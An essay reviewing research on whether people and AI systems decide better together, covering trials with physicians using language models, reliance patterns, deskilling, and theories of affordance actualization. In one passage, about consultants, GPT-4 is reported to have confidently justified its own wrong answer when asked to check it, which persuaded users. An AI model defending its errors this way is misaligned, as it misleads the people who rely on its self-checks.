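But the recommendation alone matched the majority view on 84.7% of the conversations in the dataset. If those in the experiment were typical, people who copied it every time would have outscored those who had the signals by about 24 points, so the result is a long way from synergy. Guo and colleagues do not separate decisions with right recommendations from those with wrong ones, but the totals set a minimum for under-reliance. With no signals, people were wrong on about 50% of the conversations and the recommendation on 15%, so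 on at least 35% they went against a right recommendation. With ComplLLM's signals, the minimum is 24%. (Participants may have had a reasonable excuse, because toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, and anyone who sincerely disagreed with the majority counted as wrong.)

Even ideal use of the signals would have raised accuracy only from 84.7% to 87.8%. Most of the possible improvement would have come from people making better use of a recommendation they already had.

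## Do the findings hold for language models and in real workplaces?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI produced a fixed prediction, which people could only accept or reject. A language model such as GPT-4 replies to whatever a person types, so the quality of its advice depends partly on the question. Trials with language models have still mostly shown the same pattern as the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

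### Trials with physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial with 50 American physicians, run in late 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as search engines and medical reference sites, and the other half had only the usual resources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses, without knowing who had used GPT-4.

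The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not show even human augmentation. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which rules out synergy. However, this score comes from only three runs through six cases, and the researchers had refined the prompt in advance, while the physicians had to write their own.

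Two later trials with GPT-4 were more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about patient care in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In the other trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers responded to the suggestion that physicians in the first trial had been bad at prompting by giving GPT-4 standing instructions for working with a physician on a diagnosis. They tested it as both a first and a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with the model outperformed those with conventional resources in both trials, but neither trial showed them outperforming the model alone. The standing instructions may have helped physicians use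 GPT-4, but the trial did not demonstrate synergy.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' first and final answers, so their reliance patterns can be worked out. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each first answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, and could change theirs. CORA searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. The physicians had to say whether each passage supported CORA's answer.

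The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with CORA. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the same questions, so the result is augmentation without synergy. The physicians rejected CORA's answer 61 of the 171 times that only CORA was right, and adopted its wrong answer 17 of the 48 times that only they were right. As in the four clinical datasets that fell short of synergy, under-reliance reduced accuracy more than over-reliance did. With CORA's help, the physicians gave 36 fewer correct answers than CORA alone, and would still have given 19 fewer if they had never followed its wrong advice.

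The citations influenced which advice they followed:

| The physician's view of the citations | Right advice accepted | Own right answer kept against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 15 cases in which physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one that seemed to have support. But the citations were informative. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support and 66% when most did not. The physicians treated missing support as a stronger warning than it was. In the bottom row, CORA was right in 50 disagreements and the physician in 25. The physicians kept their own answers in 56 of these 75 cases and were right in only 23 of the 56, so they failed to correct CORA reliably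 even where they had most reason to doubt it.

These figures don't establish that citations caused the behaviour, because every physician saw citations, and a physician who already liked an answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Some of the overall improvement may also have come from physicians taking a second look.

CORA produced its errors itself, but in other studies researchers have planted errors in the advice to see whether physicians would catch them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Such a trial is good evidence that over-reliance occurs, but it provides little evidence about synergy because the researchers decide how often the model is wrong.

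The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. The 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases, based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. They had the model for two cases, any resource they liked for two, and no AI for the other two. Experts had rated the possible actions for each case in advance. A plan's score combined its precision (the share of its recommendations that were appropriate) with its recall (the share of appropriate actions that it included):

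F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scoring gave more weight to actions with more serious consequences. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but lower than leading models alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every suggestion they received, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and the advice GPT-5.4 had given them. The physicians and the model together therefore had enough information for synergy, at least relative to the model as the physicians had used it. However, the scoring favours long, complete plans. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if a plan only implied it, so physicians may have lost points for writing briefly.

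| Trial | Model | Without AI | Model alone | With AI | Human augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | not shown | no |
| *Management Reasoning* | GPT-4 | – | – | 6.5 points above no AI | yes | not shown |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | GPT-4, customised | – | – | above no AI | yes | not shown |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | yes | no |
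| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | lowest | highest | in between | yes | no |

### When the advice depends on the question

Physicians can fail to benefit from a model because they reject its advice or because they never get good advice from it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides conversations that help distinguish these two causes. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

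The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant finished with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, the participant had no correct answer to accept or reject, because GPT-4o had given a wrong answer or no clear one. This often happened because the participant had asked a slightly different question or left out a detail. A reliance pattern would not show this kind of failure if its middle digit came from the model's benchmark score instead of the conversation.

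Conversely, something in the way people asked sometimes helped the model. Among questions that the model almost never solved alone but the human–AI pair got right, the model had given the right answer in nearly half of the conversations.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed these data, using 11,008 answers from 667 people. They wanted to separate a person's ability to solve problems alone from the ability to solve them with AI. Raw scores are a poor guide because some people get harder questions than others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. If p is the probability of a right answer, then

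alone: ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β

with AI: ln(p / (1 − p)) = κ − (β + γ)

θ is the person's ability alone and κ is the person's ability with AI. β is how hard the question is for people alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when they have AI. If θ − β is 0, the person has a 50% chance of being right. If κ − (β + γ) is 1 for the same person and question, the chance with AI is 73%. Most people answered only three questions alone, so the method pulls extreme estimates towards the average to avoid mistaking luck for ability.

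People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B raised their accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, but they measure it against the person alone, so it meets the standard for human augmentation. The gain includes cases in which someone copied a right answer from the AI.

They also report that people with GPT-4o outperformed the model alone, which they say scored 71%. This would be synergy in the strict sense, but the result depends on how one tests the model. Chang and colleagues had tested each model both by allowing only a single letter as the answer and by letting it write freely, as it would in a chat. The 71% appears to come from the single-letter test, in which a model can't write out its reasoning before answering. When GPT-4o could write freely, it did better at mathematics than the people who used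 it. Across all subjects, people with GPT-4o did worse than the model writing freely on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With the weaker Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

The same problem affects one of the main arguments that people were doing more than copying the AI. Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, but they identified those questions with the single-letter test, and the model may well have solved some of them in conversation. A separate analysis using the free-writing scores is more convincing. On questions that both the person and the model would probably have got wrong alone, pairs were 4.6 points more accurate than someone who always followed the better of the two (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). This is good evidence of synergy on these hard questions, but not overall.

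For contrast, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people saw fixed AI advice on reviews and logic questions. People with the advice did worse than people alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, and Riedl and Weidmann conclude that the benefit came from following the AI when it was right. Yet the human–AI pairs were more accurate on average than either people or the AI alone, so by the strict standard this example of mere advice-taking is the clearer case of synergy. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that other questions would have given different results, the pairs' lead held up for both kinds of review but not for the 20 logic questions.

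Trying to separate the two abilities is useful whatever the gain is called. If they were the same, an employer could choose the best people to work with AI by testing them without it. The correlation between θ and κ was 0.34 in the full sample but 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose ability the researchers could measure more precisely. The abilities therefore seem to overlap considerably but not completely. People whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the model had and what it still needed also tended to do better with it. The evidence for this is tentative, partly because the rating gave credit for politeness, such as saying hello.

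### Forecasting

In a forecasting task, people can't look up the right answer, so it's harder to learn when to trust a model. Byun and Wilder combined people's forecasts of survey experiments with GPT-5's, and the combined forecasts were slightly more accurate than people's alone, which counts as augmentation. Participants didn't see the model's forecasts before making their own, so the study measures how much useful information the model could add, not whether people would use it.

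Better forecasts also have to lead to better decisions. Byun and Wilder consider a scientist who will run an experiment only if it has a good enough chance of a large effect. Suppose she expects an effect of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and needs an effect of at least 2. Her chance of success is 2.3%. If a model's forecast raises her expectation to 0.2 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.8, the chance falls to 1.2%, because the smaller standard deviation outweighs the higher expectation. If she looked only at whether the model was more optimistic than she was, she would wrongly conclude that the experiment was more likely to succeed.

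### Evidence from clinics and firms

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases. The best evidence from real clinics comes from older kinds of AI that read images.

Sánchez reviews the main trials. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so AI support did not increase the rate of false alarms. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients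 when software marked suspicious spots on the video, compared with 40.4% without it.

These large trials in real patients are strong evidence of human augmentation, but they cannot establish synergy because neither had an AI-only group. Such a group would hardly be possible in colonoscopy, because a person has to steer the instrument.

AI systems in use can also perform worse than their buyers expect. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a system that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Staff who followed its warnings would have been relying on weak predictions.

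*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a rare randomised trial of a language model with real patients, who used the chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes written by doctors who did not. It did little better than chance, which they take as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. This eases concern about over-reliance, but the doctors may equally have ignored useful advice. The similarity of the notes also doesn't show whether the decisions in them were right.

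*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to advise a chief executive on which brand to back. About 27% handed over the whole task and barely edited the result, 60% worked with the model continuously, and 14% used it only for selected parts. The last group chose the right brand most often. Some of those who worked with GPT-4 continuously asked it to check its answer, but its confident justification of a mistake persuaded them.

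The consultants chose their own way of working, so the more capable ones may simply have preferred to keep control. Candelon and colleagues also give no score for GPT-4 alone, so their account doesn't show whether there was synergy.

### Losing the skill to correct the AI

People who use AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study, which Sánchez also reviews. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

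The study compared two periods without randomisation, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right for a single study of this design. The study also doesn't show how long such a loss would last.

Even so, a real loss of this size would matter for synergy. When the AI is more accurate than the person, synergy depends on the person correcting its errors, and she can do that only on cases she would get right alone. In the earlier example with 100 scans, the doctor's score of 87 with the AI came from the 70 scans that both got right alone, 8 of the 10 that only she got right and 9 of the 15 that only the AI got right.

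Suppose that, after a year of relying on the AI, she can no longer solve 5 of the 10 scans that only she used to get right. If she treats the advice as before, she keeps her own answer on 4 of the remaining 5 and accepts the AI's answer on 9 of the 15 that only the AI gets right. Their combined score falls to 70 + 4 + 9 = 83, below the AI's 85, so the synergy is lost even though neither the AI nor her trust in it has changed.

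The damage would be easier to repair if she had lost her skill on scans that the AI gets right. The highest possible score would still be 95, and she could make up the loss by accepting more of its advice. The colonoscopy study did not report which adenomas the doctors stopped finding. If the software would have caught them all, the loss matters mainly when the software is unavailable, but if some were of a kind that it misses, neither the doctors nor the software would find them.

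Candelon and colleagues report that the consultants who handed the whole task to AI learned no more about the business or about using AI. A new employee who works this way may never acquire the skill. That would not show up in a study that compares people's performance before and after they start using AI.

### A moving target

Newer models have replaced every language model in these trials. Better models probably make augmentation easier to achieve, because people can gain more by following them, but they make synergy harder to achieve unless people become more selective about when they overrule them.

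Let c be the share of the AI's errors that a person corrects, and r the share of its right answers that she turns into wrong ones. The pair is more accurate than the AI when

c(1 − A) > rA

In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34%) and ended up wrong on 67 of the 644 questions it got right (10%). At those rates, they could improve only on a model with an accuracy below about 76%, and CORA's was 87.5%. With GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA's accuracy was 93% on the larger set of questions from which the trial drew its own.

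The next table shows how little room a very accurate model leaves, for a person who catches 60% of its errors in 1,000 cases.

| AI's right answers | Errors the person catches | Right answers she can spoil and still beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | 90 of 150 | 89 (10%) |
| 950 | 30 of 50 | 29 (3%) |
| 990 | 6 of 10 | 5 (0.5%) |

In the last row, she must accept 99.5% of the AI's right answers while spotting most of its mistakes, which now occur in only one case in 100. She also gets little practice at recognising them. The trials with physicians were too small to show whether people catch rare but dangerous errors.

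Another model may also be able to do the checking instead of a person. Wu and colleagues had language models review one another's plans for the same kind of medical case. This helped when the final reviewer was a strong model, and models were better at reviewing work from another company's model than their own. Where such checks are available, human–AI synergy requires the person to improve on what several models achieve together.

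People have a firmer advantage when they have information that the model lacks. Written cases largely remove this advantage, because the physician and the model work from the same text, which someone else has prepared. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient, notice that he is short of breath on the stairs, or ask why he stopped taking his tablets. Trials with written cases may therefore underestimate how much physicians could add. A doctor who types everything she has noticed into the chat loses most of this advantage, though the model's advice should improve.

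Patients may want to discuss with a person which risks they are willing to take, and a hospital may need someone who can answer for a decision. Sánchez notes that responsibility is easy to assign to a licensed clinician but spreads across developers, hospitals and users when an AI system makes the recommendation. These reasons can justify keeping a doctor in charge even if the model alone would be right more often. But giving a doctor the final say does not by itself make decisions more accurate. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had the final say gave 36 fewer right answers out of 736 than CORA did.

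## Has the affordance account been tested, and do other theories explain more?

The physicians in these trials often had good advice but did not make better decisions with it. Affordance actualization theory describes this gap between being able to do something and doing it, and researchers have applied the theory repeatedly since Strong and colleagues published it in 2014. But the account remains untested for decisions made with AI, because no published survey or experiment appears to measure together what an AI system lets its users do, what they do with it, and how accurate their decisions are.

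### What later studies did

In *How do Unintended Consequences Emerge from EHR Implementation?*, Trocin, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people do not actualize the affordances that a system's designers expected them to. A region in north-eastern Italy had introduced an electronic health record through which doctors could send prescriptions and test results. Between November 2017 and June 2018, the researchers interviewed 31 people: 16 doctors, eight patients, six pharmacists and the project manager. They identified four kinds of action from recurring themes in the interviews.

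| Action | Example | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Flexing (using the system in a roundabout way) | The form has no space for the dose, so the doctor prints the prescription and writes the dose by hand | Extra paperwork |
| Bypassing (giving up on the system) | The system has no code for a drug, so the doctor writes a paper prescription | Longer visits and a longer wait for the medicine |
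| Avoiding (refusing to use the system) | A private clinic accepts only printed prescriptions, so a patient has to find a copy shop | More work for the patient |
| Reorganising (using the system to change how work is done) | An assistant drafts prescriptions, and the doctor checks and sends them | A more interesting job for the assistant |

Their comparison of flexing and bypassing is the most relevant to AI advice. When the system was slow, some doctors did other tasks while they waited, then finished the digital prescription. Doctors who also typed badly gave up and used paper. The same fault led to different actions depending on the user's skill, as expected if an affordance is a relation between a person and a technology.

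Trocin and colleagues acknowledge that these are people's impressions. They had no measurements of whether visits became longer, and they held the interviews soon after the system arrived.

Two short conference papers apply the theory to AI. *Realizing AI's Potential* (Hoang, Leong and Tan, 2025) identifies four affordances of AI in creative industries: generative, regulatory, analytical and operational. *Actualizing Affordances of Artificial Intelligence in Creative Industries* (Hoang, Leong and Jeon, 2025) draws on interviews at several South Korean gaming and webcomics companies and lists five: generating content, automating tasks, personalising, designing interactions and protecting intellectual property. The companies gained efficiency and new kinds of creative work. They also met resistance, worries about authenticity and a loss of skill, and kept adjusting how they used AI. Neither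 paper is about decision accuracy.

Surveys of health-record users come closer to measurement. In *Actualization of Electronic Health Records Affordances*, Qahri-Saremi, Mueller-Luckey and colleagues (2018) investigated which personal and behavioural characteristics lead people to actualize a record system's affordances. Other survey researchers have related actualization to physicians' job performance, but job performance includes much more than diagnostic accuracy.

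The closest thing to a test of the affordance account is the trial of CORA by Chanda and colleagues, who were not using the theory. The trial provides an action (judging whether the citations supported the advice), a reliance pattern and a measure of accuracy for every decision. But every physician had to check the citations, so the trial can't show what checking added.

### Naming affordances after the fact

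A researcher who interviews people about a system they already use can find an affordance to match almost anything they did. *Philosophical Issues in Affordance* makes this criticism of information systems research, where most discussion of affordances is retrospective. It adds that the resulting lists vary widely and that few researchers have suggested how they relate to one another. The two papers on creative industries share two authors, a theory and a subject but list different affordances, and a third paper could list a different set again without contradicting either.

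Naming affordances afterwards is normal when building a theory from a single case, as Strong and colleagues did, but the concept doesn't require it. Warren predicted which stairs people would see as climbable before testing them, and interface designers decide what a product should let people do before it exists. This defends the concept well but the research less well, because someone still has to test a list of affordances from one study on new people.

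### Disputed definitions

Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, argue that researchers have never agreed on what an affordance is. Some treat it as a property of an object, so that a chair affords sitting even when no one is there, and others as a relation between the object and a person. Liao and Holz think neither group has explained how people learn to perceive affordances or why people sometimes misperceive them.

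They propose separating what a person can actually do from what she infers she can do. Her inference consists of her confidence that she could carry out the action and its predicted utility, meaning how good she expects the result to be. She learns these estimates by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting them. She may recognise an option because it resembles something she has done before, or imagine carrying it out, as people do when they wonder whether they will fit through a narrow door.

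This version implies that outcome feedback could make people less watchful when AI advice is very accurate, a consequence Liao and Holz do not discuss. Suppose a radiologist can recheck a scan in two minutes, and catching an error is worth 30 minutes of work to her. If one recheck in ten catches an error, the average recheck is worth three minutes, more than the two it takes. If the AI improves and only one recheck in fifty catches an error, the average recheck is worth 36 seconds, and she will learn from feedback to stop checking. Checking less might be sensible if the few remaining errors are minor, but dangerous if they are serious.

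Liao and Holz support their theory with thought experiments, so it needs data as much as the older ones do.

In *Affordances and Information Systems Research*, Mesgari, Mohajeri and Azad (2021) examined 21 prominent studies and found that some presented as being about affordances were actually about what users perceived or did. They recommend distinguishing between the affordance, how people learn about it, whether they perceive it, and whether they act on it. Most of the studies focused on action, and few looked at learning, which is the part that outcome feedback should affect.

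Researchers can test the theory despite the dispute over definitions, because Strong and colleagues chose the relational definition. The dispute does harm when researchers switch between definitions, as Bao, Gong and Yang did when they described an affordance as a capacity of the AI.

### Explaining success by "actualization"

If a hospital buys an AI system and its diagnoses improve, one can say that the staff actualized the system's affordances, and if the diagnoses don't improve, one can say that the staff failed to. Unless someone measures actualization separately from the diagnoses, both statements only restate the result.

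The Italian study partly shares this problem. Trocin and colleagues define bypassing as not actualizing an affordance. One of their examples is a patient who requests a prescription online, gets no confirmation and contacts the doctor to check that the request arrived. But the patient did make the request, so in the ordinary sense she actualized the affordance of requesting a prescription. The researchers also sorted actions partly by whether people ended up using the system, so calling an action "bypassing" cannot explain why someone stopped using it.

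In affordance actualization theory, an action is distinct from its immediate concrete outcome, so researchers can measure the two separately. In the Seoul emergency department, for example, Park and colleagues could record whether a physician changed an order before knowing whether she should have.

Affordances are harder to measure than actions. Mesgari and colleagues call measuring them "inherently difficult", but they describe some methods from the psychology of perception. One is to find the action boundary, the range within which an action is possible for a given person. For example, a stool affords sitting only if its height suits the sitter's body. For AI advice, a researcher could gradually blur a set of scans to find the point where a radiologist can no longer tell whether the AI is right. Another is to time how long people take to begin an action, on the assumption that they respond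 faster to possibilities they perceive more easily.

Researchers can also use questionnaires to study affordances. Mesgari and colleagues describe a three-item scale for social shopping sites, which covers commenting on products, reacting to other people's comments and sharing shopping experiences. Such a scale can show what people think they can do, but not whether a doctor who thinks she can spot the AI's mistakes actually can.

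### How strong an affordance is

Anderson and Robey (2017), in *Affordance potency*, treat affordances as a matter of degree. Potency is how strongly a person's abilities and a system's features fit together in a particular work environment. This helps with cases such as the physician who types badly, who may seem either to lack an affordance or to fail to actualize it. In terms of potency, the affordance exists but is weak, and speech-to-text software would strengthen it. According to Trocin and colleagues, the paper shows that limited skills and awkward system features in an adverse workplace can lead to tweaks, workarounds and unintended use.

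Anderson later applied the idea to change over time at a healthcare organisation that had modified its record system to improve the care of patients in alcohol withdrawal. Such modifications worked best when users knew both the organisation's goals and what the system's features made possible.

Potency could explain why two doctors with the same AI get different results, but only if researchers measure it before seeing the results. They could test each doctor's skill at reading scans, time how long the software takes to open the original image, and count the minutes available per patient. If they infer high potency from successful use, they can't then use it to explain that success.

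Even a good measure of potency would not show whether an action is wise. A large button for accepting the AI's advice, for example, gives accepting high potency whether the advice is right or wrong. Explaining appropriate reliance would require comparing the potency of accepting advice with the potency of checking it.

### Three rival frameworks

Any account of synergy should address three findings. Average synergy was higher in experiments with outcome feedback, although the evidence for this is limited. Synergy was much more common when people were better than the AI alone. In the clinical datasets that did not show synergy, clinicians rejected a great deal of the correct advice and followed much less of the incorrect advice.

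*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) organises the subject around three mental functions that a team has to share. In reasoning, the AI can point out inconsistencies, while people weigh values and remain accountable. In memory, the AI can store and retrieve records, while people supply experience that nobody has written down. Teams also need to know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. In attention, the AI can monitor a stream of data without tiring, while people deal with unusual cases. Rules about who decides and when to pass a case on coordinate the three functions.

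This framework may explain feedback too flexibly. Gonzalez and colleagues write that trust can drop sharply after people see an AI make a mistake, and also that conspicuous mistakes can help people learn when to trust it. Both claims have some support, but without a rule for when each happens, the framework is consistent with any effect of feedback. Its account of reliance errors has the same problem. People may rely too much on AI and stop paying attention, or rely too little because the stakes are high, but the framework gives no reason to expect that under-reliance would cause six to eleven times as many wrong decisions as over-reliance in the four clinical datasets without synergy.

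Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains on complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors. The claim about different errors agrees with the arithmetic of synergy and with the experiments by Hemmer and colleagues. The claim about uncertainty resembles the prediction by Bao, Gong and Yang and has the same weakness. Gonzalez and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis to support it, but the results there varied most clearly with whether people or AI did better alone.

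They also claim that clinicians and AI together outperform either alone when the clinicians learn to question the AI and the AI supplies evidence. This would be important support for the affordance account if it held up, but the paper they cite for it is an experiment on how patients rate medical consultations.

The emphasis on memory suggests a risk that studies of single decisions miss. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper that laid some of the groundwork, warns that people who trust an AI to keep track of knowledge may form fewer memories of their own. If so, a team could do well for months while its members become less able to correct the AI.

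Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, drew up a list of six elements that designers should consider, based on workshops and recent research:

- the social and technical context
- assumptions about how people make decisions
- the people involved
- the AI's capabilities
- the interaction between people and AI
- evaluation that goes beyond accuracy

Turchi and colleagues note that synergy can arise as people learn a system's strengths and limits through repeated use, citing Berger and colleagues. Because they adopted this finding, it cannot also count as a successful prediction. Their list of elements is more useful for noticing what an experiment has left out. Most of the pooled experiments, for example, had one person, one AI and a fixed goal, while a hospital may have several doctors who disagree about the goal. Turchi and colleagues do not say which element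 matters most or what would happen if one changed.

Ferrario and colleagues instead ask when a patient or regulator is justified in accepting a decision that a person made with AI. In their view, a record of synergy is evidence that this way of working is reliable, alongside evidence about scientific standards, training and monitoring. Reliability doesn't require synergy, because following a perfect AI would be reliable even though nobody could outperform it. Synergy doesn't guarantee reliability either, since a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone and still be bad at the task.

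They say they are not looking for a theory of when synergy will arise, so it would be unfair to fault them for not predicting the three findings. Their view implies that if people learn from feedback, the way they work with the AI changes, and last year's results become weaker evidence about this year's decisions. A software update has the same effect.

Ferrario and colleagues also ask whether synergy is worth its cost:

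net gain = Δ − λc

Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better of the two alone, c is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest improvement an organisation would accept per unit of cost. The doctor who scored 87 out of 100 with an AI that scored 85 alone prevents two errors. If her involvement takes two minutes a scan, c is 200 minutes. A hospital that wants at least one prevented error per hour sets λ at 1/60, so the net gain is 2 − 3.3, or −1.3. The synergy is real, but too small to justify the doctor's time by that standard.

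| Account | Outcome feedback | Who is better alone | Reliance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance actualization | People adjust what they do | No prediction | No measure of right or wrong advice |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Can improve trust or damage it | Expects gains where errors differ | Expects both kinds |
| Turchi and colleagues | Synergy can grow with experience | No prediction | Recommends measuring them |
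| Ferrario and colleagues | Makes older evidence less relevant | A perfect AI rules out synergy | Treats them as evidence about reliability |
| Ordinary learning theory | Helps if people can see signs that separate good advice from bad | No direct prediction | People repeat what has worked |

Ordinary learning theory, in the last row, is the idea that people repeat actions that turned out well and learn which signs go with good results. It fits the feedback finding at least as well as the affordance account does. It also suggests why feedback seemed to help most when the AI explained its advice, since explanations give people more signs to learn from. The affordance account needs an extra assumption to explain that pattern.

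Learning theory also has trouble explaining some findings. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who watched a statistical model outperform them became less willing to use it. If they had simply learned from the results, they should have become more willing.

The model by Amin and colleagues explains the role of relative ability better than any of these accounts, because it uses the accuracy and overlap of the two sources to derive when advice will help, harm or produce synergy. But it assumes that people keep making the same mistake, so it doesn't explain how feedback would change them.

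One part of the affordance account goes beyond learning. When the clinics in the original study had poor results, staff also changed the technology and moved tasks to other people. Participants in a typical experiment can't do either, because the software and rules are fixed. The feedback result, even if reliable, is therefore not evidence for the affordance account over ordinary learning.

### A test that could separate the accounts

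A better experiment would vary feedback and the work setting while keeping the AI the same. Researchers could record one system's answers to a set of scans, then show every participant the same advice, including the system's real mistakes. The AI should be somewhat more accurate than the participants, because human–AI pairs usually fall short in that case. To address the objection by Hullman and colleagues, researchers should tell participants how common the condition is and how their answers will be scored.

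The experiment would have three stages:

1. Each participant gets 20 scans with the AI's answers, unlimited time and an instruction to check every answer. This measures how well she can tell right advice from wrong when she tries, which is the affordance.
2. Each participant works through 100 practice scans. A random half of participants learn the right answer after each one. Independently, a random half have time to check and may overrule the AI freely, while the others have a tight quota and must justify every disagreement to a supervisor.
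3. Everyone judges another 100 scans in the same work setting, without feedback. The software records the first judgement, every check, and the final decision.

Researchers would have to define a check beforehand, such as opening the original image at full size for at least ten seconds, and count it whether or not it led to the right answer. They should also ask participants how often they think the AI is right on each kind of scan, to measure what participants have learned separately from what they do. Since judging a scan before seeing the advice may make people stubborn, the advice could appear immediately for a random half of the scans in the last stage. The other half would supply the reliance patterns.

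The two explanations predict different results. The scores in this table are invented and assume that the AI alone gets 85 out of 100 scans right.

| Work setting | No feedback | Feedback, if learning is enough | Feedback, if people must also be able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and freedom to check | 84 | 88 | 88 |
| Quota and supervisor | 82 | 86 | 83 |

If learning is enough, feedback should add four points in both settings. If people must also be able to act on what they learn, it should add four points in the first setting but only one in the second. Assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of five points, the experiment would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that three-point difference, compared with the 50 in the first trial of GPT-4 with physicians.

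Careful people may both check more and decide better, so a link between checking and accuracy would not prove that checking helps. Researchers could test this by having the software require a check on a random tenth of the scans, then comparing the results with similar scans where checking was optional.

Even if feedback helped more in the freer setting, that would not establish the affordance account, because an economist would also expect people to check less when checking takes more time or effort. The first stage provides a stricter test. If the affordance account is right, people who could tell good advice from bad when given unlimited time should gain a lot from checking, but only where the setting lets them use that ability, and everyone else should gain little in any setting. If the first stage does not predict who benefits, the concept of an affordance adds nothing to what feedback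 and time pressure already explain.

An experiment this short could not test whether people improve their results by changing the tool or the workplace. To test this, researchers would have to follow clinics for months and let a randomly chosen half decide when and how the advice appears, while keeping the AI itself the same.
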